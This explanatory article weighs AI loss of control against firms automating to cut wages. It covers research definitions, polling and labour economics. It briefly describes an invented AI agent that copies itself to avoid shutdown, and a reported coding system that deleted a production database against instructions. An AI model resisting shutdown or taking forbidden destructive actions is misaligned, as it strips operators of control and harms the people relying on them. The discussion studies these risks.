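# Why loss of human control over AI is judged less likely than firms using AI to cut labour costs

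## Two fears about AI and the terms for comparing them

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) centres on two fears. One is that AI systems will escape human control, which some researchers think could lead to human extinction. The other is that firms will use AI to cut labour costs, and that the harm to workers and society will build up over years. Some economists, ethicists and computer scientists judge the first to be less likely, but others reject that judgement. The judgement is also easy to misread, because people use "loss of control" and "misuse" in several senses.

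Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In one, a software company uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, to keep its website running without interruption. The engineers give the agent the passwords to their cloud servers. When they try to switch it off, it has already copied itself to other machines, because a shutdown would interrupt the website. The engineers never wanted it to do this, and they cannot stop it because when they delete one copy, another takes over.

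In the other case, a telephone company employs 400 people to answer customers' questions. Its managers buy an AI system that handles most of the calls for a tenth of the wages, keep 40 staff for the complaints it cannot settle, and dismiss the rest. The system works as its makers promised, and the managers could switch it off at any time but do not want to.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control, in its broad sense, means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity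 to do so, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The opportunity comes from a deployment decision, an organisation's choice about where, how and with what oversight to use an AI system, such as the engineers' decision to give the misaligned website agent the passwords.

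Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, people need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared this definition with the one in the international report's 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". They applied both definitions to a real incident, in which a coding system deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the European definition, but it does not meet the international one because people regained control easily.

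Stix and colleagues therefore proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they took from an American government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in extinction. They acknowledge that their chart of these scenarios is weakened by using the same cost estimate for how severe a scenario is and for how hard it is to interrupt. A vast failure that engineers could halt within an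 hour would have no proper place on it. The three degrees still work well as terms, and they stop people from citing a wiped database as proof that catastrophe is near.

Loss of control can also vary in speed. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a sudden loss, in which a single superintelligent system acts against humanity, from a gradual one, in which many systems become so embedded in society that people lose their autonomy without anyone intending it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, considers gradual emergence more likely. Chin's gradual pathway begins with AI displacing human labour, as in the telephone company example but on a larger scale. Some researchers call the result gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces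 human participation. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control and distinguish it from the "active" kind that their definition describes. People who call loss of control unlikely normally mean the active kind, at the bounded or strict degree.

### Misuse and lawful cost-cutting

Cost-cutting automation is a firm's decision to replace paid human work with AI mainly to lower its wage bill. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, describe the motive as basic economics, since firms gravitate toward technology that can do skilled work at a much lower marginal cost. They argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be that it disrupts workers' agency and economic dignity.

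The word "misuse", which critics often apply to this practice, fits it badly. In everyday speech, misuse of AI means using it in ways that harm others, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Unlike the fraudster, the telephone company broke no law. It did what it set out to do, and its customers may even get a cheaper service. Whether it did wrong is in dispute, and calling the dismissals misuse assumes that it did.

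The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses "misuse" in this broad sense in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), an article in the Oman Observer. He considers the most immediate danger to be "misuses of non-superintelligent AI by humans". His main example is an imaginary Corporation X, which controls highly capable AI. It could set out to destroy democracy, or it could damage democracy as a side effect of enriching itself and its shareholders until inequality was too great for democracy to work properly. This danger is real, but if misuse includes the unintended results of profit-seeking as well as fraud and sabotage, the claim that misuse is more likely than loss of control becomes very hard to deny and gives little information about layoffs. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that they fear misuse may be thinking of scams rather than layoffs.

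### Accident, misuse and structure

An older classification fits the telephone company better. In 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically, most clearly with malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this left out a large class of harms, which they called structural. A technology can change people's incentives in ways that lead to harm, even when it works as designed and no one obviously abuses it. They gave the example of Europe's railways before 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring on a war that few of them had sought.

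Cost-cutting automation is a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement as one, occurring if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour. Their test for a structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. If the telephone company's managers decided to keep all 400 staff, a rival with a smaller wage bill could undercut them, and the jobs might still go. If the dismissals are misuse, the natural response is to restrain or shame the firm, whereas a structural harm calls for changes to the taxes, laws and bargaining power that made dismissal profitable. Critics of the industry still have some reason to be wary of the structural label, since it can excuse everyone who made the decisions.

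Loss of control falls mainly under accident, because the system does what nobody intended. It would involve misuse too if someone deliberately built or instructed a system to escape oversight, which Bengio and colleagues also consider. Their categories closely match the older ones. They place loss of control under malfunctions and labour-market effects under systemic risks, and they treat malicious use as a separate category.

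Accidents can have structural causes too. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Bengio and colleagues expect similar pressures to affect decisions about deploying advanced AI, where limiting a system's access and permissions takes time and money. The two fears therefore describe different harms that share a cause, commercial pressure.

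### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

People who argue over which fear should take priority tend to treat four questions as one: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how worried people are, and what governments and firms should do first. Answering one does not answer the others.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that each year burglars break into one house in 50, costing the owner $4,000, and fire destroys one house in 500, costing the owner $300,000. Burglary is ten times as likely, but its expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is $80 a year, compared with $600 for fire. On these figures, a homeowner should get a smoke alarm before a stronger lock, even if a recent break-in nearby has made burglary the greater worry. But if a lock cost $50 and the only protection against fire were to rebuild the house in brick, it would make sense to start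 with the lock. Priority depends on expected harm, how soon the harm is due, what a remedy costs and how well it works.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If serious harm from cost-cutting is *n* times as likely as a catastrophic loss of control, the catastrophe still has the larger expected harm if it would be more than *n* times as bad. Someone can therefore accept that loss of control is less likely and still give it priority. Insurers can take their figures from long records of house fires, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to draw on. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", with some calling it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe.

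The comparison must also be between harms of similar scale and duration. Firms already replace workers with AI, but it is unclear how much harm will follow and how long it will last. Small, recoverable failures of control have also happened. The judgement to test is therefore that large and lasting harm is less likely to come from AI systems that people cannot stop than from firms that use AI to save on wages.

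The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly drew on engineering to argue, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100 launches. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price and Connelly suggested that even the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million, was a very crude upper limit on what people should accept. The comparison is loose, since a rate per flight does not translate easily into a danger that might arise once. Their rule for deciding which risks can be ignored is sound,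 but it gives no reason to neglect smaller, more certain harms.

### How the debate split in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI systems. One paragraph of the letter includes both fears, in the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and in another about risking "loss of control of our civilization". Acemoglu was among the signatories.

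Four researchers who had written a well-known 2021 critique of large language models replied to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They named worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and complained that the letter dealt with none of them. This was slightly unfair, since the letter did raise jobs and propaganda. But its question about jobs concerned a future in which machines do everything, while Gebru and colleagues were writing about today's gig workers and content moderators.

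The split hardened on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not specify whether it would come from a system out of control or from people using one.

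Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They took the statement to be about an autonomous rogue system, and objected that any harm such a system could do was "far more likely at a much earlier stage" from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is an early form of the "less likely" judgement, but it compares rogue AI with negligent, reckless or malicious people, not with firms cutting labour costs. They also distinguished importance from urgency. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI still needed an unforeseen scientific advance, and argued that, if so, harms already under way should come first. The argument about urgency depends on that supposition, which dates from the spring of 2023.

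In June the journal *Nature* took up the complaint in an editorial. The editors wrote that talk of doomsday fuels a race between nations that suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly wrote their paper in reply and called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan also argued for addressing present harms and extinction threats together in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in *TIME* that August. Researchers have since tested whether concern about one crowds out concern about the other.

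The two camps overlapped more than their quarrel suggested. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson signed the extinction statement, and Acemoglu signed the pause letter, though he later criticised the fixation on superintelligence. An August 2026 article quoted Acemoglu as calling Brynjolfsson "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI" (Fortune, 2026).

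## What the public says when asked about both

Pollsters often ask people about AI and jobs, and about AI and human extinction, but seldom ask them to compare the danger from AI's users with the danger from AI itself. The closest to a direct comparison is a national US poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). In that poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

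At least a quarter of respondents in the same poll both chose human users and were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, since 52% gave the first answer and 73% the second. The two answers are compatible, because people could use AI to threaten survival, for instance by designing a weapon with it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result supports "more" but not "much", because someone who leans slightly towards human users gives the same answer as someone who has no fear of autonomous agents.

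The phrase "used by humans to do harm", like the word "misuse", covers far more than employers' use of AI, which is a bigger problem for reading the result as a comparison of the two fears. When the Office for National Statistics (2026), Britain's official statistics agency, asked adults in June about AI's negative impacts, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime.

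American polls that ask about jobs alongside other harms do not rank job loss first. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on employment. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to the hacking of secure systems and 65% feared significant job losses, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The 52% is therefore poor evidence that most Americans fear cost-cutting automation more than loss of control.

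### Separate ratings

When pollsters ask people to rate each concern separately, large majorities endorse both. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked adults what the American government should treat as important in dealing with AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own job, and then talked about the film *Terminator*.

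"Human control" is as broad a phrase as "used by humans". Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI system make the final decision on matters such as who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Someone who wants a loan officer to check an AI system's decision is asking for human control, but may never have considered that an AI system could resist being switched off. Some of the 8 in 10 probably had that kind of supervision in mind.

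Two September polls asked about danger from AI itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that only 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. Respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 48% to 31%.

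The *Politico* question does not specify how AI might destroy humanity. The meaning of "almost certain" is also somewhat unclear, since a person can be almost certain that something *could* happen while thinking it improbable. If the answers are taken at face value, however, the public does not regard catastrophe as science fiction.

The format of a poll question can change how common a worry appears. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in February in which people had to name their greatest concern as AI improves. Higher electricity costs came first with 29%, followed by blackouts with 24% and job loss with 21%. Eight months later, 65% of respondents to the ABC News poll feared significant job losses. Worry about jobs may have grown in between, but it probably did not triple. A question that allows only one answer leaves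 out respondents' other concerns, so the 33% who chose autonomous agents in September are a minimum for the share who worry about them.

### Expectations about jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Four polling organisations asked about this in 2026, with somewhat different wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll with the same name as the September one, asked about "job opportunities for people". CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of American jobs, and YouGov (2026) asked about the same outcome. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about the next ten years.

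| Pollster | When and whom | Expect fewer jobs | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 13–16 February 2026, American adults | 63% | No significant change since September 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| CBS News | 13–15 May 2026, 2,064 adults | 65% | |
| Gallup | 2026, American adults | 79% | 73% in 2025 |

The ten-year horizon probably explains some of Gallup's higher figure. The trends also conflict less than they seem to, because YouGov's comparison starts in September 2025, and much of the rise that the other two pollsters measured could have come earlier.

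Polls disagree about whether young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about AI and jobs, but there is much stronger evidence that young adults are becoming more worried. In the March poll, people born between 1997 and 2008 were the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities, and one of the university's researchers said the people most familiar with AI were the least optimistic about work. In the May poll, adults under 30 were the least pessimistic, at 57%, and CBS News (2026) suggested that this might be because they are more familiar with AI. Familiarity cannot easily explain both results. Gallup found that adults under 30 were still less pessimistic than those aged 45 to 59, but that the share of them expecting fewer jobs had risen from 62% to 75% in a year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reported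 rising concern among young adults.

Unusually, the May poll included a question about motives. When asked what AI companies and developers are trying to encourage, 78% of respondents said replacing human workers, 78% said gaining more power for themselves, and 68% said making tasks easier for people. The question covered the companies that make AI, and respondents might judge the employers who buy it more or less harshly.

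### Britain

British polls show the same concern about both risks. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults about AI's long-term effects, and 75% were concerned that it could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned. In a separate Opinium survey from 16 to 22 April 2026, seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

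The King's College survey also asked about severity, which most pollsters ignore. Half of the respondents thought AI's impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. Economies usually recover from recessions, so the first group expects something larger than a few difficult years in one industry.

### Concern before and after July 2026

In July 2026, several incidents involving AI agents drew more attention to loss of control than it had received before, and in September prominent people in the industry issued new warnings. There is reasonable evidence that public concern about control has risen, but it is hard to say when it rose or whether these events caused it.

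Few pollsters repeat their questions, and Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. Comparing different polls can be misleading. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and in October 64% said so to the Associated Press and NORC. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the summer's events had reassured people.

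The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania repeated its questions, mostly to the same people. Of the 1,330 adults in its first wave, which ran from 17 February to 20 March, 1,241 also took part in the second. The share expecting AI's impact on the United States to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the panel could detect a shift in opinion. But neither wave included a question about control or extinction, and the second ended on 19 July. The two waves are a useful baseline for general attitudes, but they cannot test the effect of the incidents.

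General attitudes were just as steady over a longer period. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did.

The best evidence on extinction comes from a question YouGov has repeated since 2023, about how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In its first large poll, of 20,810 American adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% among 1,989 adults in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. Concern therefore fell for at least a year and a half after the open letters of 2023.

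Concern that AI will end humanity had risen again by September 2026, but only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In early 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so concern about AI among Democrats should have been no higher than 46% at the time. If so, most of the rise to 61% would have come in the following months. However, Democrats and liberals are not quite the same group, and naming AI may bring the danger to mind in a way that "a technology" does not.

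If the July incidents alone had caused the rise, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they heard about the incidents from people who played them down. Party loyalty seems to matter. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. During that time the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI's existential risks. The partisan gap depends on the question, however. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

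The September polls also came just after two warnings from within the AI industry. According to Landymore, a researcher had just left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive had called on American AI firms to cooperate in slowing down. Polls taken that week measured the reaction to these warnings as well as any lasting effect from July. In Britain, three-quarters of adults were already concerned about a threat to humanity the previous December, so high concern there did not depend on the events of 2026.

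### Worry and likelihood

Most of these questions measure how worried people are, not whether they think loss of control is the less likely harm. The phrase "concerned about the possibility" is also ambiguous, since some people will answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how terrible it would be.

Questions about jobs usually ask what people expect, not how concerned they are, so the 70% who expect fewer jobs cannot be compared directly with the 73% who are concerned about survival. The closest to a fair comparison uses a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, that asked how likely extinction is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Between 63% and 79% of adults expected fewer jobs in the polls of 2026,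 so the public does appear to share the view that harm to employment is more likely.

The comparison is still uneven, because a modest net decline in jobs would prove most of those who expect fewer jobs right, whereas extinction is the most extreme possible outcome. It would be fairer to compare lasting mass unemployment with a large, damaging failure to control AI systems. The comparison would also need to specify the cause. Jobs might disappear because customers prefer a new AI service or no longer want an old product, not only because employers try to save on wages, and people might bring about extinction without any system escaping control.

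### Why job loss is easier to believe

One reason is that employers have often used machines to save on wages, replacing workers from hand-loom weavers to telephone operators. Outside fiction, there is no such history of systems resisting human control. People can therefore believe in job losses by assuming that an old pattern will continue, but to believe in loss of control they have to accept an argument about something new.

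In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, working with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, proposed three further reasons why warnings of extinction fail to engage people. The first was mortality avoidance, the tendency to turn away from thoughts of death. On this account, people who hear that AI may kill everybody change the subject to protect themselves, and they have less need to do so when they hear that it may shrink their department.

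Another of its reasons is exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating anything that keeps multiplying. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every year. After ten years it can handle tasks of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. Someone who sees a gain of one hour in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 11 hours. Loss of control depends on systems much more capable than most people have used, and people who forecast in a straight line may never expect such systems. The bias ought to make people underestimate future job losses too, but today's systems can already do some paid work, so people can expect AI to take some jobs with much less forecasting. In the March poll, 51% of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who underestimate exponential growth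 would be surprised in this way, but so would people who had paid little attention.

The centre's remaining explanation is that extinction has no "self-referential anchors", or points of contact with a person's own life. The Minnesota truck driver had one, because he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the highway he knew. But the polls fit this explanation less well than his example does. While 70% of Americans expected fewer job opportunities in March, only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make it obsolete. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a higher figure that spring, 41% of employed people, when it included reduced hours. Most people, then, see job loss through AI as something that will happen to others. They may know those others, or have children about to look for work, which would make the danger personal in a looser sense.

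The centre and its partners tested several messages on 1,063 respondents to find out which would move people to act. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The centre wants campaigners to build support for regulation through everyday concerns, and the test is evidence about what works in a campaign. The test and the psychological explanations have little bearing on which danger is more likely. People may find extinction hard to imagine and still be right to think it improbable. Decades of films about rogue machines may also have made them a little too easy to imagine.

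The autumn polls only partly fit the centre's account. If mortality avoidance were as strong as the account implies, we would not expect 73% of Americans to tell a live interviewer that they were concerned about human survival, or 17% to call AI's destruction of humanity almost certain. People were plainly willing to consider the idea once it was in the news. The forced-choice question, on which 52% chose human users, looks like better support, but that answer includes bioweapons and cyberattacks as well as the proximate harms that the centre recommends talking about.

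People do not always act on their beliefs, however, and the account fits their actions better. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high. Most people who expect a catastrophe would presumably want to vote about it, so either the expectation is shallow or something is keeping it from affecting their politics. That poll came before the July incidents. In September, 48% favoured a pause in development and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, but agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and neither figure measures whether AI had become a higher priority for anyone.

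## The case that cost-cutting by firms is the likelier harm

Writers and economists who think cost-cutting is the more likely harm start from how firms ordinarily behave. Wages are a large expense for most employers, so they already have a reason to reduce them. Most legal systems let a firm dismiss staff it no longer needs, sometimes after notice and severance pay. Firms can already buy AI products that answer calls or write code. People can lose their jobs to an AI that has no goals of its own and does what its buyer wants. A catastrophic loss of control, by contrast, requires a system that is able and inclined to defeat attempts to stop it.

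Some employers openly attribute job cuts to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Executives may prefer to credit AI for layoffs that have other causes, so such statements are better evidence that firms want to use AI to cut labour costs than that AI can do the work.

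The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". The title of his 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", compares AI with a management consultancy. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders took up Chiang's 2021 remark in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in August 2026. They imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things to them, or the practice's managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that market incentives decide which happens.

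The example of firms using AI to cut labour costs shows where the harm would come from, but not how likely it is compared with loss of control. Commercial pressure can also contribute to loss of control, so the fear of losing control may be a fear about capitalism too.

Hazra and colleagues, who called the disruption of work possibly the greatest immediate risk, partly answer this by arguing that people's judgements about distant catastrophes are often biased and poorly founded, so AI safety researchers should not rely on them alone. But biased judgements can underestimate the risk of catastrophe as well as overestimate it. Their title says that AI safety should "prioritize" the future of work, but in replying to those who would concentrate on catastrophe, they ask only for additional attention to work.

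Layoffs would also become a large and lasting harm only if AI were good enough to replace people in many occupations, new work arrived too slowly or paid too little, and governments failed to make up the difference. Each condition has some precedent, which is an advantage over the case for loss of control. Daron Acemoglu has done more than anyone else in this group to explain when these conditions would hold.

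### The task model

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed the model behind most of this work. They describe production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. At the telephone company, the tasks include explaining a bill, logging a fault and calming an angry customer.

For each task, the firm compares the cost of using a person with the cost of using AI to produce the same output. Suppose an agent earns $20 an hour and settles ten billing questions an hour, or $2 per question. If an AI system costs $1.50 per question but settles only half of those it receives, each settled question costs $3 and the firm keeps the agent. If the price drops to 80 cents, each settled question costs $1.60 and the firm automates the task. It begins with the tasks where AI has the greatest advantage and stops where people become cheaper.

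The demand for labour then depends on three effects:

change in labour demand = productivity effect + new-task effect − displacement effect

The displacement effect is the work that people lose to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for the remaining human tasks when lower costs let the firm cut prices and sell more. The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is the demand for work that did not exist before, such as investigating complaints that the AI system mishandles. In the model, the gains from the second and third effects need not match the displacement.

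### So-so automation

If a task costs $30,000 a year in wages and AI can do it for $27,000, the firm saves $3,000 while a worker loses $30,000 of pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", which displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. The firm has a good reason to automate, but the saving is too small to create much demand for labour elsewhere.

Mediocre technology can be worse for workers than excellent technology because it replaces their labour but cuts costs only slightly. For example, a product might take ten tasks, each costing $30,000 in wages. If AI takes over one of them for $27,000, total cost falls by 1%, from $300,000 to $297,000. If the firm passes the saving on and customers still spend $300,000 in total, they buy about 1% more. Pay for the nine human tasks then rises from $270,000 to about $272,700, so the productivity effect offsets only about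 $2,700 of the $30,000 in lost wages.

If AI could do the same task for $3,000, total cost would fall by 9% and sales would rise by almost 10%. Pay would rise to about $296,700, close to where it started. But AI that cheap would probably take over more than one task, and each additional task would increase the displacement.

The fall in AI's cost from $27,000 to $3,000 is also an example of what economists call the deepening of automation, an improvement in a task that machines already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu neglects deepening. It always raises wages in his own model, and the post credits it with most of the growth of the second industrial revolution, when electricity and machine tools improved processes that were already mechanical. Acemoglu set it aside on the grounds that generative AI affects quite different tasks from those that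 earlier digital technology automated. That is a fair answer for work that people still do, but it becomes weaker as AI takes over more tasks, since later improvements to those tasks will count as deepening.

What happens to the dismissed worker matters even more than the quality of the AI. If she starts an equally productive job at $30,000 the next day, she loses nothing and the economy gains $3,000 a year. Five weeks out of work would cost her roughly what the firm saves in a year, and six months would cost her about five times as much. A new job at $25,000 would leave her $5,000 worse off every year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found that displaced workers suffered large and persistent losses of earnings. Quick re-employment at the same pay would remove most of the harm, but it therefore cannot be taken for granted.

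### Why markets may automate too much

If firms automated only where society gained, cost-cutting would still hurt some people, but a government could in principle compensate them out of the gains. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives several reasons to expect firms to automate even where society does not gain.

One is the American tax code, which places a much heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that invest in algorithms to do the same work. Suppose $4,000 of the task's $30,000 cost is tax on employment, and the AI system carries no such tax. The worker would do the job for $26,000, which is less than the $27,000 that the AI system costs, but the firm still saves $3,000 by dismissing her. If both were taxed equally, the firm would have no reason to dismiss her.

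Workers' bargaining power gives firms another reason to automate. Workers who are essential to a profitable product can often obtain more than they would earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Managers can capture it by making those workers replaceable. If the worker on $30,000 could earn only $24,000 in her next best job, replacing her with AI at $27,000 saves the firm $3,000 but costs her $6,000. The other $3,000 is wasted, because the firm pays $27,000 for work she could have done for $24,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target high-rent tasks for automation. Firms in conflict with a union have a further reason to automate, since it makes them less dependent on the union's members.

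AI can reduce labour's share of income without replacing anyone. Managers who can monitor every keystroke have less need to motivate staff with good pay. In Colombia, the call-centre contractor Teleperformance used an AI system to watch employees through cameras in their homes, record them as idle if they stopped typing for too long, and send managers screenshots of suspected infractions such as eating at the desk.

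The companies that make AI have their own reason to favour automation, since they have built their businesses around selling it. Start-ups that hope to sell to those companies, or be bought by them, tend to build similar products. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is to build machines that can exceed all human capabilities. This explanation is the hardest of theirs to test, and they admit that they have little idea how to change the ideology.

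### The layoff trap

Competition may add to the problem. Dismissed workers are also customers, so if many firms dismiss staff at once, all of them may lose sales. That prospect may not deter any one firm, because in a formal model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving while the lost spending is spread across every firm in the industry.

Suppose, for example, that the $30,000 worker recovers 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, and that she used to spend half of her income on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these two rates in their illustration. Her income falls by $21,000, and the industry loses $10,500 of sales. If seven equal firms share the market, her former employer bears only $1,500 of that loss. It saved $3,000, so it comes out $1,500 ahead, while its six rivals lose $9,000 between them.

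The rivals face the same choice. When all seven firms dismiss one such worker, each saves $3,000 and loses $10,500 of sales, ending up $7,500 worse off than if nobody had automated. A firm that refuses does worse still, since it saves nothing and still loses sales when the others dismiss workers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which the best choice for each party leaves them all worse off. Managers may foresee this outcome and automate anyway. With three firms, each would bear $3,500 of the sales lost from dismissing one of its own workers, more than the $3,000 it saved, and none would automate.

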